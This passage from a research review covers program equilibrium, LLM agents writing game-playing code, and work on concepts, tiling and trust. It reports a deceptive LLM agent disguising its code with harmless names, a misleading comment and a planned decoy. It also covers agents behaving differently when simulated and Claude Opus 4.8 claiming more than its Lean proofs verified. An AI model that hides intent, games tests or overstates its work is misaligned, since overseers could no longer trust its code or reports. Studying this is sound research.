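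Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which a program becomes more common if it earns more than average. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and all 1,000 ended in full cooperation.

The results depend to some extent on which programs are available:

| Set of programs | Extreme equilibria | Populations that reach full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Seven (without CUPOD)** | 21 | 100% |
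| **Eight** | 21 | 100% |
| **Ten (with two trolls)** | 35 | 97.5% |
| **Twelve (with CIMCIC and a related program)** | 69 | 100% |

One of the trolls defects only against DUPOC and cooperates even with DefectBot, which helps DefectBot and hurts DUPOC. These figures also hold only if the short proofs of failed searches don't exist. If they do exist, the eight programs' share falls to 95.9%.

None of the four sets includes PrudentBot. If the short proofs exist, PrudentBot would earn 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from DUPOC, so players would do better by switching to it whenever their opponent used a mixture of those two. The mixtures would then no longer be equilibria. The equilibrium in which both players choose DUPOC is safer, because no program can earn more than 2 against DUPOC.

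### When programs see only part of each other

All these results assume that a program can read its opponent's full code. Duclaux and colleagues then relaxed this assumption with a model of partial transparency, in which a program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. The model reduces to ordinary open-source game theory if the distribution always gives probability 1 to the true program, and to the original game if the distribution is the same whatever program the opponent submits.

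Their main theorem concerns what they call undetectable deviations. A player has these if they can replace any program they might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move they like. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria without randomization are exactly those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

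The proof is by contradiction. If two programs cooperated in equilibrium, one player could replace their program with an indistinguishable one that defects. The opponent's program would receive the same information as before and still cooperate, so the player who switched would earn more, and the original pair could not have been an equilibrium. For example, if a program is given only its opponent's behavior on a fixed set of test inputs, the opponent can behave well on those inputs and defect on any others. Cooperation therefore depends on whether a program's information would reveal a change in its opponent's move, and a great deal of other information about the opponent may not help.

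Between the two extremes, Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. They adapted the eight programs so that each cooperates if it gives a high enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. They called this minimum probability the program's caution. The information came in two forms, one that blurred together programs with similar behavior and one that blurred together programs with similar code. In each case they looked for the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

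| Caution | Threshold, similar behavior | Threshold, similar code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1.0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below it, none did. Nearly all ended in mutual defection, though in a few narrow ranges they cycled. But a cautious version of DUPOC that acts on probabilities can cooperate with a defector by mistake, so it loses the protection against defectors that made the original attractive. The clean thresholds also depend on there being no short proofs of failed searches. If such proofs do exist, more cautious programs can have cooperative equilibria at some low levels of transparency, lose them at higher levels, and regain them at still higher ones.

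## Cooperation by simulation and by similarity, 2019–2025

The most obvious way to predict what a program will do is to run it. Critch's programs search for proofs instead, partly because two programs that run each other never finish. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent that is a large neural network. Caspar Oesterheld found a small change that lets programs run each other and still finish. He and several colleagues later extended the method to more players, and showed that agents can also cooperate when they know only a score of how similar they are to each other.

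### A program that sometimes doesn't look

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Jessica Taylor had earlier described a version that queries an idealized oracle for the probability that the opponent will cooperate.

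Suppose two of these programs play each other and ε is 0.1. Each time either program runs, it has a 90% chance of simulating the other and a 10% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. The average chain therefore contains nine simulations, and only about one chain in 200 reaches 50. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

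This is an equilibrium only if defecting doesn't pay. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperating gives the other player 2 and defecting gives oneself 1. Suppose the opponent defects with probability d. The FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)(1 − d), or 1 − (1 − ε)d, and the opponent's expected payoff is:

2[1 − (1 − ε)d] + d = 2 − (1 − 2ε)d

If ε is below one half, the opponent's average payoff falls as d rises, so the opponent does best by never defecting. With ε at 0.1, a program that always defects averages 1.2 instead of 2. Cooperation is easier to sustain when it is worth more. In the version Oesterheld described to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), cooperating gives the other player 3, and the same calculation allows any ε up to two thirds.

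The calculation requires the opponent to be as likely to defect in the simulation as in the real game. This always holds in the theory, because a program receives the same input in both cases and so can't cooperate only when it is being tested.

A smaller ε punishes defectors more reliably but lengthens the chain to roughly 1/ε calls. Filan found this wasteful, since two proof-based programs only have to find their proof once. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could detect that the two programs will only call each other, and skip to the result.

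The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld showed how to turn any strategy that depends only on the opponent's last move into a program for a single game, which inherits the strategy's properties, including how far an opponent can exploit it. Tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector in the first round, and the FairBot similarly averages 0.9 against DefectBot instead of a possible 1.

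Programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs. CIMCIC, for example, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This is easy to prove against the ε-grounded FairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's move, so both programs cooperate.

### Should it exploit a program that always cooperates?

Like the original FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with CooperateBot even though it could earn more by defecting. Filan thought this was a real weakness, because most things an agent meets, such as a water bottle, do not respond to how the agent treats them. People also enter badly written programs in tournaments, and a good program should exploit those programs.

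Oesterheld was less sure about exploiting CooperateBot. A player might choose at random from a series of programs that begins with CooperateBot. The second program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot, the third only with opponents that cooperate with the second, and so on. If the player draws the second program, it defects against any opponent that exploits CooperateBot. A player who knows the theory might well choose this way, but an inanimate object such as a water bottle won't.

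It is also hard to define exactly which opponents are safe to exploit. The natural test is whether the opponent would still cooperate if the agent defected, but this requires the agent to reason about the consequences of a choice it may never make. PrudentBot checks whether the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, which is easier to define but only shows how the opponent treats a different program. Oesterheld suggested that the question has a clearer answer in games where programs can run their opponents but not read their code. The agent could then replace each of the opponent's calls to the agent's program with a fixed move and see what the opponent does.

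### Three players and a shared list of random numbers

With three players, a program that simulates both of the others can set off a rapidly growing number of simulations. If ε is 0.1, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, those start an average of 3.24, and so on. The process has only a one in nine chance of finishing.

Simulating one of the other players at random works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program can respond to any defection by defecting against everyone. It fails when the punishment has to target the player who defected. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which two players can each either give everybody 3 or keep 8 for themselves. The third player can punish only by taking 3 from one of them and giving it to the other. If the third player simulates one of them and sees a defection,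 it can't tell whether that player defected unprovoked or was punishing the other.

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to control the random numbers that the simulated programs use. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The count is three, which the program treats as three earlier rounds of a repeated game:

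1. It runs all the programs, including itself, on the list starting from 0.04. They find no earlier rounds, so they make their opening moves.
2. It runs them on the list starting from 0.81. They find one earlier round and respond to it.
3. It runs them on the list starting from 0.35, where they find two earlier rounds.
4. It now has a history of three rounds, and chooses its real move in response.

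Every simulation stops at the same number, so the process finishes with probability 1. The number of calls would still grow exponentially, but most are duplicates, so a program that stores its results needs only one simulation per player per round, or an average of 27 for three players when ε is 0.1. The program can also use strategies that depend on the whole history, such as defecting forever after a single defection.

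If all players receive the same list, this method can achieve almost everything that CliqueBot-style programs can. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem for these programs. Any combination of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if the players could reach it together and it gives each of them more than the others could force them down to. The payoffs can be unequal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, for instance, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. They would average 1.2 and 2.4 respectively, both more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection.

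The programs may also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, since nobody else can predict the result. Filan thought players might find it hard to agree on such a rule, since each might see private randomness as their own business. Oesterheld accepted that some games should allow it, for example to let a player choose a password. The players must also agree on one of many public sources of random numbers, and Oesterheld conceded that this need for coordination was a drawback of the new method. If players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still finish, but their play no longer exactly matches a repeated game.

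### What simulation can't do without shared randomness

If each player has a separate list, some of these equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
- A pirate who defects gets 14, and those who don't get nothing. If all three defect, the third gets nothing.
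- If two or more pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- A lone lawyer can't stop a defector, and costs the client one gold piece if nobody defects.

Two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so by the folk theorem, programs with a shared list can sustain full cooperation. With separate lists, pirate 1 can profit by defecting with probability 3/4. Her program bases the decision on a number that all the simulations in a chain share, so simulating more rounds doesn't make the others more likely to catch her. Each of the other two detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what she really does, so they both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. Otherwise she gets 14 if she defects and 10 if she cooperates, an average of 13. Her expected payoff is therefore at least 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 =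 10.75. If the others punish her by defecting instead, she averages about 10.66.

Other programs that rely on simulation don't do any better. Cooper and colleagues considered all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, provided they don't threaten to run forever. The proof for the pirates goes like this:

1. Give each program a round number, equal to the depth of the simulations it runs. A program can detect only what the others do in earlier rounds.
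2. Let t be the latest round for which pirate 1 has at least a 3/4 chance of being in round t or later. Suppose she defects whenever she is.
3. If the others respond by defecting, she still averages at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5, so they have to hire lawyers. If she defects with probability p and they both hire lawyers with probability s, she gains 4p(1 − s) − s. To prevent a profit, s must be at least 3/4.
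4. Pirate 2 can detect the defection only from round t + 1 onwards, so he must have at least a 3/4 chance of being in round t + 1 or later.
5. Now suppose pirate 2 defects from round t + 1 onwards. By the same reasoning, pirate 1 must have at least a 3/4 chance of being in round t + 2 or later. But t was the latest round for which she had that chance, so this is impossible.

The loss is limited to certain games. Cooper and colleagues proved a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. These include the Prisoner's Dilemma and the game with the third player who moves money from one player to another. Simulating an opponent several times can also help. Suppose one player can keep $3 or send it to a partner, who receives $6 and either returns $4 or keeps everything. If the sender simulates the partner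 once and sends the money only if the partner is fair, a partner who is greedy a quarter of the time averages $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair. If the sender requires fair results from two independent simulations, the same partner averages only $1.69. Nobody has yet fully described which equilibria simulation can reach with private randomness.

### Cooperating on the basis of a single number

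In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked whether agents could cooperate with much less information. In their setup, two people each submit a policy for playing a game. Before moving, each policy receives one number that measures how differently the two policies make this decision. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that the same code produced them both.

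In the main example, each player's policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the reported difference is at or below it and otherwise defects. The reported difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each player. Cooperating gives the other player 3, and defecting gives oneself 1.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, the difference is never too large, so both always cooperate and get 3 each. Suppose player 1 lowers hers to 0.9 to defect more often. The gap is now 0.1, so she cooperates only if the noise is at most 0.8, and player 2 cooperates only if it is at most 0.9. She gains 0.2 from her own defections, but being less similar to player 2 makes him defect more often too, which loses her 0.3, so she averages 2.9. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs she would break even, so neither player would gain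 by deviating, but the equilibrium would be fragile.

Cooperation isn't the only equilibrium even here. Both players can choose the same threshold anywhere between 0 and 1 and cooperate only some of the time, or both can choose thresholds so low that they always defect. The equilibria also depend on how the noise is distributed. If it follows a bell curve and cooperation is worth 2, both players must choose the same threshold, no higher than the peak of the curve, so they cooperate at most half the time.

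Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues' main theorem is another folk theorem. Any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold them to is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The proof needs only a score that is 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part in the outcome when the score is 0 and punishes the other player when it is 1.

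The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because whoever designs this score must know the intended outcome in advance, and the score then works much like CliqueBot's check for identical code. A second theorem restricts the score to more natural measures, for example by requiring that no policy be rated more similar to an agent than the agent's exact copy. It shows roughly that in symmetric games where payoffs are sums of separate contributions, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. Programs that can read each other's full code have no such guarantee and can end up in any of the equilibria with unequal payoffs.

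Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn to cooperate in this way. They trained two policies in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other's current version. Starting from random policies, the agents generally ended up defecting. As with the value-based learners of Bell and colleagues, the existence of a good equilibrium did not guarantee that ordinary training would find it. When each policy was first trained to cooperate with copies of itself and to play its best response against randomly generated policies, the agents reached equilibria with partial cooperation.

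### Improving the outcome without agreeing on it

Folk theorems leave players with many equilibria and no way to choose between them, so negotiations can still break down. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer studied what people can do about this when they delegate decisions to representatives, such as AI systems. Suppose two countries each send a representative who can demand a disputed territory or give way, and the countries go to war if both demand it. The countries could instead send representatives with lawyers and no army, and instruct them to treat a lost lawsuit as if it were as bad as a war. The new game has the same structure as the original, so the representatives should play it the same way. If both demand the territory, the countries pay legal costs instead of going to war, and every other outcome is as good as before. This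 is a safe Pareto improvement, which leaves nobody worse off however the representatives would have played. Neither country needs to estimate the chance of war or agree on who should get the territory. But each must be able to verify the other's instructions, and the argument depends on representatives playing games with the same structure in the same way.

### Language models that write and read programs

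Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, presented in December 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write them instead. They first tested whether models could read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To rule out clues from names such as "TitForTat", they also tested versions with the comments removed and every name scrambled.

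| Model | Answers at once | Reasons first | Reasons first, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small** | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| **Kimi K2** | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| **o4-mini** | (always reasons) | 87.6% | 84.2% |

The models correctly interpreted most of the programs from their structure alone, but did worse on programs that make random choices. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the task was fairly easy, because the opponent always made the same move. None of the questions involved the mutual dependence that makes a pair of FairBots so hard to predict, where each program's move depends on what the other will do.

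In the main experiment, two agents running on Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy in words, then turned it into code. While running, the new program could read the opponent's current program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment ten times for each pairing of three kinds of agent. One kind was told only to maximize its score, another to do so as cooperatively as possible, and a third to deceive its opponent where that would help.

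They used two games: a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses 2 points.

All three kinds of agent scored highest against cooperative opponents. The other agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In GPT-4o's classification of the strategies, the cooperative agents mostly defended themselves, and only the deceptive ones regularly used feints. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

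One deceptive agent planned to simulate its opponent's next move in the Coin Game and hide that it was doing so. It planned to use harmless-looking names, a comment describing the method as a slightly improved simple rule, and a decoy function that would never affect the result. The program it wrote did simulate the opponent but left out the decoy. A model that can read another program's code may therefore still misunderstand it, especially if the code's author wants to mislead it.

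Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which kinds of agent would spread in a population where agents with higher scores are copied more. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximized their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations could end up with either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on their initial mix.

These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than they seem, because in a game of ten rounds an agent can reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The agents increasingly did this. Their programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat. A single round would have been a better test, because the programs could then have cooperated safely only by examining each other's code.

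A smaller experiment has the same problem. Two DeepSeek-V3 agents that could not coordinate each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. However, the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, which would produce similar figures even if the programs never judged similarity.

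Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, independently had a language model rewrite one player's code as a best response to the other's. After each attempt, the model received the score and the results of automatic tests for bugs. Lin and colleagues report success in several coordination games and in a game where agents gather food together. Players in these games mostly want the same thing, so the results don't show whether the method could overcome the temptation to defect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite discouraging earlier evidence on that question, from 2020 work in which reinforcement learning agents failed to reach cooperative equilibria even though they were transparent to each other.

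### Which assumptions real systems meet

Few real systems run on code that their opponents can read. Trading firms have good reason to hide their code, since one firm's gain is usually another's loss. Bidders in an auction don't publish their algorithms, though the auctioneer may publish the one that picks the winner. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically, are closer to being readable by all parties. Oesterheld also imagined a charity publishing the code that decides its donations. Even then, other parties need some way to check that the published program is the one making the decisions.

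Simulating an opponent doesn't require understanding it, so simulation suits neural networks better than proofs do. But someone must still be able to run the opponent's model with the same instructions and information it will have in the real interaction. Running nine simulations in a row takes almost no compute for a short Python program, but a great deal for an AI agent that needs hours of work to reach a decision. More seriously, the equilibria no longer hold if an agent can tell a simulation from the real interaction, because it can then cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. In the theory, this can't happen because a program receives identical input in both cases, but that would be difficult to arrange for an agent that can search the web or check the time.

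A similarity score avoids most of these drawbacks, but somebody has to produce it and both sides have to trust it. It is easy to tell when two agents run on the same model, but different instructions can make them behave quite differently, so the score has to reflect how they will make the decision at hand and change if one of them becomes more willing to defect. No standard measure does this for language models. In Kundu and colleagues' tests, Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores, so a false score might lead them to cooperate with an agent that will defect.

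Copies of one model with the same instructions come closest to meeting all three assumptions. But the same company often controls both copies and could directly train them to cooperate with each other. The theory would be most useful for agents built by rival companies or governments, but those rivals have the strongest reasons to keep their code and models secret.

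## What the former MIRI team has worked on since 2024

Since leaving MIRI in June 2024, its former agent foundations team has worked less on how an agent should make decisions and more on concepts and trust. Sam Eisenstat has developed a theory of what makes a set of concepts good, and Abram Demski has studied when one reasoner can trust another. Scott Garrabrant co-wrote *Factored Space Models*, a December 2024 paper that compares finite factored sets with causal graphs. Demski still works on updateless decision theory (UDT), but mainly because he thinks it explains how an agent can trust its later self.

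### Condensation

In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), Eisenstat asked how to organize information so that particular questions about it are easy to answer. Classical information theory is instead about recording everything as briefly as possible, and one usually has to unpack all of a well-compressed file to find a single fact.

Demski explained the idea in a review, *Condensation* (2025), by describing an information desk. The clerks answer questions from a fixed list using notebooks, each tagged with one or more of those questions. A guest asks all their questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The less text the clerk has to fetch, the better. The amount of text stored and the clerk's thinking don't count.

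Take a restaurant with a three-course menu that changes daily. The chef buys either fish or lamb and uses it in both the starter and the main course. She grills or roasts each of them, and dessert is either cake or fruit. Each of these four choices is a fair coin toss, so recording the whole menu takes 4 bits. Here are three ways to organize the notebooks, with the number of bits the clerk has to fetch:

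| Guest asks about | One notebook for everything | One notebook per course | Separate notebook for "fish or lamb" | Least possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dessert** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Starter** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Starter and main** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **All three** | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The single notebook is perfectly compressed, but a guest who only wants to know about dessert has to wait for all of it. With one notebook per course, the clerk fetches "fish or lamb" twice for anyone who asks about both the starter and the main. The third arrangement gives "fish or lamb" its own notebook, tagged with both courses, so the clerk fetches as little as possible for every set of questions. What the chef bought is a latent variable, something nobody asked about but that we posit because it makes the answers easier to store.

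In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables, called givens, and the notebooks are latent variables. The entropy H of a variable is the average number of bits needed to record it. For a set of questions Q, the cost is:

cost(Q) = sum of H(Y | the latents with all of Y's tags and at least one more), over every latent Y tagged with a question in Q

The condition inside H lets a notebook depend on more general ones that the clerk always fetches with it. For example, a notebook on fluid mechanics can rely on the one on differential equations because the reader will have both.

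The amount of information needed to answer Q can never be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. If it equals that minimum for every Q, Eisenstat calls the arrangement a perfect condensation. How often each question comes up then doesn't matter, because no other arrangement would need less information for any Q.

### Why good solutions agree

Eisenstat's main theorem shows that people who condense the same givens well must end up with similar concepts. If Anna and Ben each find a perfect condensation of the menu, both must have something equivalent to "fish or lamb", tagged with the starter and the main. But their other notebooks need not match one by one. For the starter, Anna might write "grilled" or "roasted", while Ben writes "usual" or "unusual", because this chef usually grills fish and roasts lamb at other restaurants. Anna can't translate Ben's "usual" into her own terms until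 she knows whether the chef bought fish or lamb.

The theorem therefore compares each latent together with all the more general latents above it. In two perfect condensations, these combined variables determine each other exactly. If the condensations are only nearly perfect, a person using one can recover almost all of a concept from the other, though they may need to look in neighboring latents for some of it.

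Perfect condensation requires that the answer to any one question determine every latent tagged with that question. The menu meets this condition, since anyone who knows the starter knows whether the chef bought fish or lamb, but many ordinary latents don't. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time. If the bias has its own notebook, answering a guest who asks about a single toss takes 1.47 bits, although 1 bit would be enough. If each toss has its own notebook and none records the bias, answering a guest who asks about two tosses takes 2 bits, although 1.68 would be enough.

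Some cases don't even allow an approximate solution. Suppose the three questions are the values of two fair bits and whether the bits are equal. Any two of the answers are independent, so a notebook shared between questions would only increase the number of bits needed to answer some of them. But without shared notebooks, answering a guest who asks all three questions takes 3 bits, although the answers contain only 2 bits of information. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement on the concepts only if the world can be condensed well.

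### Natural latents

John Wentworth's theory of natural latents has a similar aim. A natural latent for a group of variables satisfies two conditions, at least approximately. The variables are independent of one another once the latent is known, and any one of them is enough to work out the latent. "Fish or lamb" is a natural latent for the starter and the main. Any two natural latents for the same variables determine each other, which is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. A condensation can contain many latents that cover different groups of questions, including details relevant to only one question, such as how the chef cooked the starter. Wentworth's theory leaves such details out. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective, and wanted to explain why minds share concepts without assuming one correct way to represent the world. But Eisenstat's theorem,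 as it stands, does identify a correct set of latents whenever perfect condensation is possible.

### What condensation might be good for

In *Condensation*, Demski suggested two uses for Eisenstat's theory. Researchers could treat the internal activity of a neural network as the givens and look for latents that people can understand, or they could design new kinds of models that organize information this way from the start. Both uses would need a method for finding good condensations, but the theory only provides a way to score them.

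The theory also assumes, unrealistically, that a clerk can do unlimited calculation, the same idealization that makes AIXI impossible to run. Its rules for fetching notebooks are hard to justify except by the results they produce. If the clerk could instead follow instructions about which notebook to fetch, the most efficient arrangement would be a separate notebook for every possible combination of questions, and there would be no reason to form shared concepts. Demski thought that penalizing storage as well might bring the concepts back, but nobody had yet worked out that theory.

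One reader of the review said that mathematical theories of alignment tend to be too general, rely on doubtful assumptions and ignore something essential, such as how much computation is needed. Condensation is open to all three criticisms. But it proves that there are conditions under which different minds must share concepts, which researchers had mostly only hoped was true.

### When an agent would leave itself alone

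Demski mainly works on the tiling problem. A property of an agent tiles if an agent with that property would not want to remove it from its successors or its later self. The name comes from the way tiles repeat across a floor. If an AI system's safety constraints did not tile, its developers would have to make sure it never got the chance to remove them.

In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he listed three other reasons to study tiling. The same mathematics could describe when people are justified in trusting an AI system, and when an AI system would let people correct it. Tiling is also a test of decision theories, since a theory that recommends replacing itself is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory (CDT) fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

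As far as Demski knew, everyone else who had worked on tiling had stopped. He thought this was partly because people expected powerful AI to arrive soon. He expected that a few people focusing on tiling would improve the results considerably, but he thought the theory was still far from giving developers any advice they couldn't work out for themselves.

Earlier research on tiling focused on agents that act only on proofs, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to it. Demski lost interest in that approach because Löb's theorem doesn't apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities.

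In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) proved two basic results for such agents. In their model, a policy specifies an action for every possible observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to take particular actions later. For example, a robot might rewire itself tonight so that it will refuse a bribe tomorrow. Every policy has an "effective" version that behaves the same way outwardly without any self-modification. Under the effective version, the robot pretends to rewire itself tonight, then refuses the bribe tomorrow.

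Both theorems assume fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. Some assumption like this is necessary because the environment could otherwise punish agents just for not modifying themselves.

The first theorem is that an agent using UDT 1.1, the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. This follows in one step from fairness, which makes the effective version of any such policy just as good. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything the agent will ever do, so no part of the agent has to trust another.

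UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's original version, is more realistic because it decides what to do for one observation at a time. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press either a red or a green button on each of two attempts, with its memory erased in between, and knows each time which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If r is the probability it assigns to pressing red on the other attempt, the expected payoff in dollars is 5r for pressing red and 10(1 − r) for pressing green. If r is more than two thirds, the agent will press red, although it would do better by always pressing green. It would therefore have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

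The second theorem rules out such cases by assumption. It assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. Under this assumption and fairness, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action.
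2. By fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good overall.
3. By the coordination assumption, the effective version's action in this situation must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one.
4. But the effective version contains no self-modifying actions, so the agent can't have strictly preferred one.

Demski and colleagues also acknowledged that this result is weak, because the agent trusts itself on the basis of what they called "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They began to replace it with narrower assumptions, such as that each self-modification changes only one other decision, and described all their results as sketches. The theorems show that tiling is possible without running into Löb's theorem, but not how an agent could have good reasons to trust a successor more capable than itself, which is what MIRI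 originally wanted to explain.

### The 2025 project and what followed

In the spring of 2025, Demski worked on tiling with four mentees, Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov, through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, though a draft already existed in 2024. In *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), Demski reported that the group had kept meeting weekly and that he had written a second paper, *Communication & Trust*. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modification as a separate class of actions whose effects are certain, while *Communication & Trust* allows that any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, as any action of a physical machine might. Demski called this an incremental improvement.

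Demski's plans for 2026 relied heavily on Eisenstat's work. He wanted to define agency, alignment and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in a way that would still make sense if an agent began to describe the world in different terms. A successor might lack the concepts used to express its predecessor's goals, and the tiling theorems don't cover this possibility because they use one fixed list of observations and actions. Demski said that most of his hope for solving the problem came from condensation.

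### A new argument for updatelessness

Demski wrote *Coherent Care* (2026) partly for some friends who remained unconvinced by UDT. They hold that UDT and its rivals don't conflict because they answer different questions. UDT identifies the best policy, while CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) identify the best act once the agent is in a given situation. Demski replies that an agent is a set of related decisions with a common purpose, so a theory that judges each decision separately leaves out what makes something an agent.

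Demski also proposed a stricter definition of a decision problem. It requires a procedure that can take any method of choosing, run it, and calculate what happens, whereas philosophers usually describe a situation and ask what the agent should do in it. Having this procedure makes it possible to check whether the agent's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that they match how often things happen to agents who use that method.

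By this standard, the smoking lesion problem, a common argument for CDT, is faulty when applied to a CDT agent because it gives the agent false beliefs about itself. A CDT agent smokes whether or not it has the lesion. If it knows this, it can't also believe that its smoking is evidence of the lesion.

The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem passes the test. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would leave the small one after seeing that the large one is full. An agent that would take both boxes never sees a full large box, so it has no false beliefs in any situation it actually encounters. UDT gets the highest average payoff across all problems calibrated in this way.

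This depends on the kind of calibration required. Demski considered another kind, under which an agent that sees a full box must allow that it may exist only in the predictor's imagination. This second kind favors theories in which agents update on what they observe. He preferred the first kind because it seemed to cover more problems, but thought he might be persuaded that the two were equivalent.

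Demski also acknowledged a drawback of UDT, which is that it needs a prior as well as the agent's current beliefs. EDT needs only the beliefs, and CDT needs the beliefs and some information about causes. It is unclear what the prior would be for a real agent, or which mathematical facts it should include. Demski's proposed remedy, "open-minded updatelessness", lets the agent stay committed to a prior it doesn't fully know yet. He hoped to extend this to values, so that an AI system could serve people who are themselves unsure what they want. He had not turned this proposal into a theorem.

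### Trust between logical inductors

*What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes Demski's most recent project, which sets updatelessness aside. He and Anson Berns use logical induction to model both human scientific and philosophical progress and the improvement of AI systems. They ask when the humans would be justified in trusting the AI systems. They adapted a criterion of trustworthiness from philosophical work on deference, then looked for arrangements that meet it or provably fail to.

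AI did much of the mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote proofs and checked them in Lean, but several times Demski found a large gap between what the AI claimed and what it had verified. He had not read the Lean proofs and was rewriting the results by hand to make sure he understood them. He couldn't say whether AI had sped up the work, but felt that he could now keep making progress in a way he couldn't before. The results are best treated as conjectures until he has finished checking them. The mathematical model also leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, and its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

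Demski also has a more practical line of research. In a January 2026 post, he described what he would study if he worked directly with language models instead of on agent foundations. His profile on the website of MATS, a research mentoring programme, describes his nearer-term work as "guessing ahead". If the theory of trust succeeds, it should eventually produce advice for the engineers who build AI systems, and Demski tries to guess that advice now and turn it into experiments. Within about a week of his post, he had found someone interested in trying some of the experiments.

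## Who paid for the work and where it was done

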